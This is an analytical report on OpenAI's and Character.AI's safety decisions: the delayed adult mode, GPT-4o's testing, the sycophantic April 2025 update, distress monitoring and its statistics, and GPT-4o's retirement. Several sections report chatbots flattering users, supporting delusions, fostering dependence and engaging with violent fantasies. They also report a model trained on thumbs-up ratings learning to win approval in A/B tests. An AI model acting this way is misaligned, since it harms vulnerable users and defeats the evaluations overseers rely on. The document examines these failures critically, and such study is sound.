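In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. After a backlash, he said the change was one example of giving adults more freedom and did not weaken protections for mental health. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2025). OpenAI told the magazine it was building age prediction and would give anyone whose age it could not confirm the under-18 version until they proved they were an adult.

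There is a fair case for the plan. Erotica is legal for adults in many countries, and a company that bans it treats hundreds of millions of adults like children. People who want it can also use other chatbots, some of which may have weaker safeguards. But sexual roleplay with a program that remembers the user and is always available could deepen emotional reliance, and minors would try to get access.

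OpenAI's advisers reportedly raised concerns about both dependence and age checks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, the company briefed its expert council on the feature in January 2026 and the members unanimously objected. One warned that OpenAI could produce an erotic chatbot that coached people towards suicide. Sherwood News adds that people inside the company shared the worries about dependence and age checks. The Decoder also reports that Altman had announced the feature without telling his staff first. If so, both the staff and the council were reacting to a public promise, and the plan would have been far easier to change before he made it.

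The same investigation found that OpenAI's age prediction had misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. According to The Decoder, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week. If the 12% is a share of those minors, the software would treat 12 million of them as adults. Even if only one in ten of them looked for erotica, that would be 1.2 million children and teenagers. Cutting the error rate to 1% would still leave a million minors misclassified.

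Age prediction seems the wrong tool for deciding who gets access to erotica. It makes sense for deciding who gets the ordinary chatbot, because asking a billion people for identification would be intrusive and many would refuse. But erotica is optional, so OpenAI could require proof of age only from adults who ask for it. Some would dislike handing over a document, and a few minors would borrow one, but the company would no longer rely on a guess. Proof of age would not address the advisers' worry about dependence, which applies to adults too. To address that, OpenAI would need a long trial with volunteers and a stated level of harm at which it would abandon the feature.

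The December date passed without a launch. QOSHE's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026) reports that the company confirmed a second postponement on 6 March 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* quotes a spokesperson as saying that "getting the experience right will take more time", while Sherwood News reports that OpenAI wanted to focus on other products. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* links the delay to the advisers' objections. All of these factors may have contributed, so the episode is only weak evidence that an advisory council can stop a launch.

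OpenAI then postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming. In August 2026, OpenAI was using an extra filter to block graphic erotic content for ChatGPT users of all ages. On 6 September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the restrictions remained in force and that the company had set no launch date.

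## Two GPT-4o releases whose testing was criticised

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released a sycophantic update to the model in April 2025. People suing the company cite the launch as evidence that it rushed its safety tests, and OpenAI has called its decision to release the update "the wrong call". Both cases show how a company weighs test results against its reasons for launching, though much of the information about the 2024 launch comes from anonymous employees.

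### The launch of 13 May 2024

OpenAI seems to have set the launch date before it scheduled the testing. As Kahn, Goldman and Hays reported in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (2024), people familiar with the company said it wanted to draw attention away from Google, which was due to present new AI features at its conference on 14 May. OpenAI scheduled its own live demonstration for the day before. The company denies this account and says only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

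The fullest account of the tests comes from a Washington Post investigation of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. In April, a representative of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, realised that the team would have little time to test GPT-4o. He agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. In the weeks before the launch, the team rehearsed the tests and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

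OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The team then ran its tests in a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said. The preparedness representative called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach, but he said a week had been enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future.

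The party is weak evidence, because OpenAI had a fallback version ready and could have held the same party after a bad result. The fallback plan is more informative. It meant that an alarming result need not delay the launch, which removed much of the temptation to explain such a result away. But the plan could help only with problems that the team found before the launch.

A source told Kahn and colleagues that the safety teams had nine days to test GPT-4o and worked more than 20 hours a day. The tests were not entirely finished or verified by the launch, although a preliminary assessment had found the model safe. According to the source, a researcher later found that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, which would have barred its release under OpenAI's 2023 framework. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests and that "medium" was correct.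 Outsiders cannot tell who was right, but a longer review might have settled the question before the release.

OpenAI also said that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May, but this is not very reassuring about rare harms. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that even in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

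### What the lawsuits add

Adam Raine's parents argue that because OpenAI rushed the launch, it did not properly test how GPT-4o handled self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that Sam Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contain similar allegations. OpenAI has denied the Raine family's allegations. In 2024, it told Kahn and colleagues that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o.

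The table separates the steps of the argument.

| Claim | Public evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk tests in about a week | Several insiders, including the preparedness representative | Strong |
| Safety staff asked for more time and a leader refused | One anonymous source, who named Murati | Moderate |
| Altman personally overruled safety staff | The Raine family and Florida cite no source for this | Weak |
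| OpenAI had planned months of testing | The Raine family cites unnamed "reports"; neither press account mentions such a plan | Weak |
| OpenAI cut its self-harm tests short | An inference from the catastrophic-risk tests and later scores | Weak |
| Better tests would have prevented Adam's death | Disputed in court | Unresolved |

The claim about Altman conflicts with the most detailed press account. Kahn and colleagues' source said that the safety teams pleaded with Murati, who had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but that this time she told them the date could not change. The same article describes Altman pushing to release another model, o1, quickly in September 2024, over several teams' objections. The lawyers may have confused the two episodes, or they may have evidence that is not yet public. Internal messages could settle the question if the cases reach trial.

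The Raine family and Florida also cite the departures of safety researchers as evidence. Florida says the rushed review led Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, to leave. But Sutskever had been absent from the company since the previous November, according to the Washington Post's report in Sun Journal. The Raine complaint quotes William Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he resigned in February 2024, so he could not have seen GPT-4o's final tests from the inside. Leike wrote days after the launch that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His criticism is evidence about the company's general priorities, but it does not show that anyone skipped a self-harm test.

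### What OpenAI tested before and after the launch

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows that some safety testing lasted much longer than a week. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on the model from early March to late June. Their topics included self-harm and the risk that people would treat the model as human. Ten testers began with single exchanges on early versions. Later groups of 30 and 65 held longer conversations, and in the final phase 65 testers talked to the model by voice in the iPhone app.

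The outside testers therefore started about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. The card focuses on voice, which partly explains why testing continued after the launch. OpenAI did not release the new voice feature in May, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* noted that the company had postponed it to the autumn for more safety tests. People could already use the text version. OpenAI does not date the four phases or say how many of the conversations concerned self-harm, so it is unclear how much of the self-harm testing came before the launch on 13 May. It published the card on 8 August, nearly three months later.

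The red teaming did produce a hint of emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers who used the new voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and, when testing ended, told it they would miss it. This led OpenAI to run its first study of ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional well-being. That autumn, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and recruited another 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice made no difference, but the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. The study was good, but OpenAI ran it months after launching GPT-4o.

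The Raine family's best evidence about self-harm testing comes from the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when OpenAI gave it single prompts, but 73.5% in multi-turn tests. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. A gap this large is worrying, and Anthropic's models show a similar one. But the 2025 scores cannot show which tests OpenAI ran in 2024, and the red teamers did hold longer conversations. The multi-turn cases may also have been harder in other ways.

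A better criticism is that red teaming can reveal what kinds of bad reply a model gives, but does not measure how often it gives them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a failure rate for long conversations about self-harm when it launched GPT-4o.

A few more weeks probably would not have fixed this. Automated tests of single replies about self-harm can run in hours, so a week was long enough for them. More time would have helped with long conversations and emotional reliance only if someone had planned to test for them, and OpenAI still had no launch test for emotional reliance when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The lack of time probably did more damage to the catastrophic-risk tests, which needed human evaluators and careful review.

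OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality several times in the 11 months before Adam died, so even perfect tests in May 2024 would have covered a different version from the one he was using.

### The update of 25 April 2025

By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers had built many candidate versions of that month's update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version known internally as HH did best. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

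OpenAI's post-mortem helps explain HH's appeal. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A company can find this kind of interaction only by testing the combined model for the fault it causes, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

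OpenAI's offline tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective doubts justified holding back an update that had tested well, and it chose to launch.

The company and its employees describe those doubts differently. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed it outside the formal test. If the employees are right, OpenAI's decision looks worse, because the team had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

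There had been earlier warnings too:

- In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how an earlier model answered questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".
- Some staff warned that relying too heavily on user preferences in training could make the model unsafe. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported this in the Wall Street Journal, according to excerpts in ziyunli's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*.
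- In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

None of these warnings was about HH itself. They do show that some people at OpenAI had reason to look for sycophancy before April.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin said that the original system prompt had also had unintended effects. This is another reason to test the model together with the prompt it will use.

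OpenAI quickly rolled back HH, but this returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. HH cannot have affected Adam Raine, who died two weeks before its release. GG came out a few weeks before his death, but it is not known whether its sycophancy made a difference.

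### Why the A/B test missed the harm

Suppose a company measures satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100 and 0.15% of its users are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal intent. If a new version lowers the at-risk users' satisfaction by 50 points and leaves everyone else's unchanged, the average falls by 0.075 points (0.0015 × 50). If everyone else's satisfaction instead rises by one point, the average rises by about 0.92 points, and the harmful version scores higher than the old one.

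A bigger trial would not solve the problem. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the company would need about 1.7 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.075 points, and it would then probably dismiss the change as trivial.

Analysing the at-risk users separately would work much better. Each group of about 6,700 users would contain roughly ten of them, and comparing the ten in one group with the ten in the other would almost certainly reveal a 50-point fall. In practice, the company would have to use a classifier to find them. If half the people it flagged were not at risk, the measured fall would shrink to about 25 points, but a few dozen flagged users in each group would still be enough to detect that.

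This example is also too optimistic, because harmed users may rate the replies highly. If at-risk users' satisfaction rose by 20 points instead of falling by 50, they would raise the average by 0.03 points, and the company would count the harm as a small improvement. Georgetown Law cites research in which people sometimes preferred convincingly written flattery to correct answers. Fortune (2026) reported that some users begged Altman to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI was preparing to retire it in February 2026. Their attachment shows how strongly people can value a chatbot that its own developer had found too flattering, though it does not prove that the model had harmed them.

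Return visits can be even more misleading, because a person who stops seeing friends and starts opening ChatGPT every day instead of twice a week looks like a success by this measure. OpenAI said only that its A/B test involved a small number of users. It did not say how long the test ran, so it is unclear whether slower harms had time to appear.

OpenAI had also used users' thumbs-up ratings to train the model and to help judge it. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial whether or not its replies were good for people. OpenAI could have checked the results independently by having clinicians score replies from both versions without seeing the users' ratings.

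### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI announced its first changes in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and added more in the post-mortem of 2 May. It said it would:

- explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good;
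- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure more closely whether models follow the Model Spec;
- in some cases, let users who opt in try an "alpha" version and give direct feedback;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it uses feedback from users;
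- train models and write system prompts to steer them away from sycophancy, and let users choose between several personalities.

OpenAI's most important promise is to block launches on qualitative evidence, because it addresses the decision that went wrong. However, OpenAI did not say whose objection would be enough to block a launch. The sycophancy tests are a clear improvement.

Some of the other measures could repeat the original mistake. People who volunteer to test an alpha version are likely to be enthusiasts, and few will be in crisis. Long-term satisfaction is a better metric than an immediate thumbs-up, but someone can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is replacing their friends. A choice of personalities may help people who dislike flattery, but a user in a manic episode could pick the most agreeable one.

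Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. It also asked who had authorised the April release and what score the update had needed to pass.

The commercial pressure continued into October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. Usefulness is surely why most users come back, but a company with such a target also needs a way to tell whether vulnerable users are coming back for the wrong reasons.

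### A shortage of time and an error of judgement

In May 2024 OpenAI's preparedness team knew which risks it wanted to test for but had too little time. A minimum review period that executives could not shorten to meet a launch date would have helped. In April 2025 the main problem was that OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than a warning from experienced testers. Another month would have made little difference unless someone had used it to investigate the warning.

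OpenAI could have investigated the testers' doubt about HH with little effort before deciding to release it in 2025. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, which OpenAI could have adapted to compare HH with older versions. OpenAI already had a working version in service, and no one has reported a deadline that forced it to launch that week. It did have some reason to go ahead, since testers often dislike a change of tone and a company that let every vague doubt stop an update would release very few.

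## Monitoring use after launch and deciding when to restrict or withdraw

Within days of OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, people on X and Reddit were baiting ChatGPT into absurd compliments, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. Harm to vulnerable users is much easier for a company to miss than a fault that people share publicly as a joke, because few people publish their conversations about suicide, and someone whose delusion the chatbot supports has little reason to complain.

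### Where a company can look

Most monitoring starts with software. In April 2026 OpenAI described how it looks for users who may be planning violence. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then review each case in context, including any pattern in the user's earlier activity. They can dismiss the case, refer it for further investigation or ban the user. Staff also check possible signs of acute distress before the company alerts a teenager's parents.

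A classifier finds only the kinds of problem its designers thought of. Reading randomly chosen conversations can reveal others, but it finds rare ones slowly. A more efficient sample includes many conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold and a few that it scored near zero.

Companies can easily collect user reports, but a person in crisis is unlikely to file one. Relatives and support groups hear about cases that never reach the company. To Vima reports that the Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for over a year, so it might well appear most often even if it were no worse than its rivals. A company could still learn from these cases how delusions develop over months of conversation.

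Sometimes a company first learns of a problem when a user dies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reports that Adam Raine's parents found months of his conversations with ChatGPT after he died. The company can study such conversations, and one can be enough to expose a broken safeguard. A single death does not prove that the chatbot caused it, since World Health Organization figures imply that about 1,500 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each week anyway.

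### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a company monitors a million users and 0.15% of them are at risk, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate for suicidal intent. A detector that catches 90% of these 1,500 people finds 1,350. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it raises 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of its 11,335 flags are correct.

The detector's false alarms outnumber its correct flags because at-risk users are rare, not because the detector is bad. About 666 users are not at risk for every one who is. If a share *p* of users is at risk, and the detector catches a share *r* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, the share of flags that are correct is *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Statisticians call this share precision and call *r* recall.

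| Users wrongly flagged | True cases found | False alarms | Flags that are right | Flags a week at 900 million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 10.2 million |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | 2.1 million |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | 100 | 93% | 1.3 million |

The table makes the stricter detectors look better than they are, because raising the threshold for a flag usually causes a detector to miss more real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI does not give the precision or recall of its own detectors.

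A company could reasonably show a crisis-line banner to all 11,335 flagged users, but it could not alert all their parents or friends, because about seven in eight of the alerts would be false. If reviewers then did a second check that kept 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones, 1,215 real cases and about 500 false ones would remain, and 71% of the alerts would be right. But the two checks together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, up from 150 with the first check alone. The calculation assumes that the checks make different mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a realistic short story about suicide.

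A company can also improve precision by waiting for repeated signs. This may explain why the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers got no alerts from new parent-linked accounts but did get some from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. Such a rule would prevent many false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time on the night of a crisis. An explicit statement of suicidal intent should probably trigger a review by itself.

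Published estimates have the same problem. A company that counted flags would report that 1.13% of its users were at risk, more than seven times the true share. It can subtract the false alarms it expects, but the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate it assumes. If it assumes 1%, it will estimate that 0.04% of users are at risk when the real rate is 0.9%, and 0.26% when the real rate is 1.1%. OpenAI's detector may be much better than this one, but OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures.

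Recall is even harder to measure. The detector in the example misses 150 people among nearly 989,000 unflagged users, so a team that checked 10,000 of those users at random would find one or two.

### The privacy cost of more review

At 900 million users, checking all 10.2 million weekly flags for ten minutes each would take about 42,500 full-time reviewers. They would read the private conversations of about nine million people a week who were not at risk. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules, but many people would still dislike having a stranger read what they wrote about a divorce or a past suicide attempt. Some would stop confiding in the chatbot, so the company would detect fewer of the people it was trying to help.

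In 2025, heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of subscribers who had opted out of AI training, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its monitoring mentions no exemption.

Stored conversations can also reach governments. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* counts 75 requests for the content of conversations and other data in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data for 62 of them. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the first half of 2026. The user base was growing and police forces were learning what to ask for, so monitoring for distress may not have caused the increase. But a company that keeps notes on which users seem suicidal has more sensitive data to hand over. It can reduce this risk by deleting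 the notes quickly. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps its safety summaries.

Software can do some of the reading, so human reviewers see fewer conversations. A second model could discard obvious false alarms and show reviewers only the relevant passages. This is still a kind of surveillance, but most users would probably mind it less.

### When to tell a relative or the police

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an alert designed with these problems in mind. An adult user nominates a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways the user could start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and sends the contact a brief message only if it agrees that the concern is serious.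 The message contains no details or quotations from the chat.

Warning the user first is respectful and may prompt them to reach out themselves. It may also lead some to remove the contact, which they can do at any time. Although an hour is quick for human review, it is slow for someone in immediate danger, so ChatGPT continues to point users to crisis lines and emergency services.

In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might tell the police when a user posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to them, out of respect for users' privacy. The journalist Laura Reiley, whose 29-year-old daughter confided in ChatGPT for months before dying by suicide, has argued that it should have reported the danger to someone who could intervene. This is a strong argument for features like Trusted Contact, but a weaker one for calling the police,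 who may frighten a suicidal person and will often be responding to a false alarm. Threats to others justify a greater intrusion into the user's privacy, because the people threatened cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its software flagged the account and reviewers examined it, but it did not inform the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. The following February, the same person carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. OpenAI's vice president of global policy then wrote to Canada's AI minister that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company could refer the case to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account.

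OpenAI said it had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer, so it is unclear how much of the revision came before the shooting. After the shooting, the company promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of its detection thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. It had discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

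Victims' families and the British Columbia government have sued, alleging that ChatGPT engaged with the attacker's violent fantasies. OpenAI tried to keep the conversations sealed, partly by citing federal communications privacy law. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's arguments in December and ordered the records released with most redactions removed. The records may show whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable given what they could see at the time.

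Looser criteria will produce more false referrals. Suppose one user in a million is planning serious violence, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. (All three rates are invented.) Among 900 million users, it would flag 810 real cases and about 90,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. People must therefore investigate each flag in detail before anyone calls the police.

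Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or at least 15 a week. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It would be even more useful to know how many cases were flagged and how many referrals police found justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027. In Canada, the law clinic CIPPIC has pointed to a gap in the rules on what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

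OpenAI is also letting ChatGPT automatically end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. This can conflict with OpenAI's instruction that ChatGPT not abandon a conversation about mental health. Both rules could apply to a psychotic user who talks about attacking the neighbours they fear. Ending the chat stops the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but the person may open a new account with no record of the earlier warnings.

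### Six responses and the evidence for each

A fault found in live use doesn't always require withdrawing the product. The table lists six responses, from mildest to most drastic, with suggested triggers.

| Response | Evidence that should trigger it | Main cost if the company is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjust a filter | A few confirmed misses of the same kind, or too many false alarms | More errors of the opposite kind |
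| Retrain the model | The same failure across many conversations and wordings | Weeks of work and perhaps new faults |
| Route to another model | A test in which the other model handles these conversations better | Users find the chatbot's manner changed |
| Restrict an age group | Serious harm in that group, or a risky feature that nobody has shown to be safe for it | Young people lose something useful or lie about their age |
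| Roll back | A credible sign that the new version is worse in a serious category | Everyone loses the improvements for a while |
| Withdraw | Serious harm that continues despite milder measures | People who depend on the product lose it |

More drastic responses do not always need stronger evidence. A rollback affects every user, but a company should not wait for proof before doing one, because it can reverse the rollback within days. In the earlier example of an update that raised the share of suicidal users who get a bad reply from 2% to 3%, a week of full use caused about 13,500 extra bad replies. If there is a 30% chance that a new update has the same fault, waiting a week to find out would cause about 4,000 extra bad replies on average, while a week on the old version usually does other users very little harm.

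Checking the suspicion is slow. By the earlier calculation, the company needs about 3,800 conversations with suicidal users for each version. ChatGPT's users produce that many in roughly half an hour, but if only 12% of flagged conversations involve a suicidal user, reviewers must read about 32,000 of them to find enough. A company can decide much sooner if it has an automated grader ready and has already measured the old version's failure rate.

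Retraining is too slow to be the only response to a dangerous fault. While engineers work on a fix, the company can route the affected conversations to another model. The company needs only modest evidence to do this, because it has to show that the other model does better, not that the first has injured anyone.

An age restriction does not protect minors whom the company fails to detect. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

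### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested that they had lost a friend or a tool they relied on for work. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours, and paying subscribers got the model back.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts under the hashtag #Keep4o from nine days that month. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. Many posters also resented having no choice, and posts that described the change as forced on them were more likely to use the language of rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the most vocal users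 objected but not how many people were attached to GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth. It also had evidence against doing so, since GPT-4o had remained sycophantic after the April rollback and the press was reporting cases of delusion among its users. That October, Sam Altman said in a livestream that the model was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. By then OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations from other models, presumably including GPT-4o, to safer ones. This was a reasonable compromise for a person in obvious crisis, but it probably did less for someone slowly becoming dependent on the model.

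On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Only paying subscribers had access to GPT-4o, so this percentage understates its popularity among those who could use it. Even 0.1% of users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

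The announcement did not mention harm, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o partly because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. If they are right, withdrawal made sense, but OpenAI should have given this reason publicly. Users who believed they were losing GPT-4o only because it was unpopular had little reason to reconsider their relationship with it.

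In early 2026, a California court combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs suing the company, argued that it should have acted sooner and alleged that it knew its chatbot was killing people. OpenAI called the situations heartbreaking and said it was continuing to improve how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress.

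The retirement also had drawbacks. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, said GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and he cried when he heard it was being retired. Another user, a former family therapist, warned that losing the model could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions. These accounts cannot show whether the model did more good than harm overall, but they suggest that a sudden withdrawal could itself endanger vulnerable users.

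Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described how some attached users were trying to keep the relationship going. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models would remain available through the API. Businesses that had built on GPT-4o needed time to move, but API access also let determined users keep talking to the model without ChatGPT's router or alerts.

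It is unclear how most of the attached users fared afterwards. Lai cites earlier studies in which people grieved after companion apps closed or changed, but her own data end in August 2025. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice in 2026, having removed the model much more abruptly the year before, and says it consulted its expert council about supporting attached users. A slower retirement would have been safer. The company could have closed GPT-4o to new users in August 2025, when it already knew about the sycophancy, and then given existing users several months to move. It could also have watched for signs of crisis among the most attached users for some weeks after removing the model.

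### Character.AI's restriction for under-18s

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots with invented personalities, including versions of fictional heroes and celebrities. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. She also alleged that the founders had known since their time at Google that such products were dangerous. Character.AI expressed its condolences, said it took users' safety seriously and asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

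It is hard to establish what the company knew before the lawsuit, but by then at the latest it knew that a parent blamed its product for a death. Its first measures were fairly mild. It added pop-ups pointing to a crisis line and reminders about time spent, and later in 2024 it released a separate version for teenagers. In 2025 it began sending parents summaries of their children's use. These measures could reduce exposure to harmful content, but teenagers could still have long, open-ended conversations with a character they loved.

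More families sued Character.AI, and lawmakers put pressure on it. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited minors to two hours a day. The deadline came thirteen months after Garcia's lawsuit.

Character.AI's restriction seems justified, and the company could have defended it much earlier. Attachment to a character is a large part of what the company sells, so a filter could not have removed the risk of emotional reliance. The company had enough reason to act without proof that its chatbots had caused a death, because it was offering minors a product designed for emotional involvement with no good evidence that this was safe. The best objection is that some teenagers would lose a source of comfort or move to an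 app with weaker safeguards. That is a reason to give them notice and support, but not to continue their access indefinitely.

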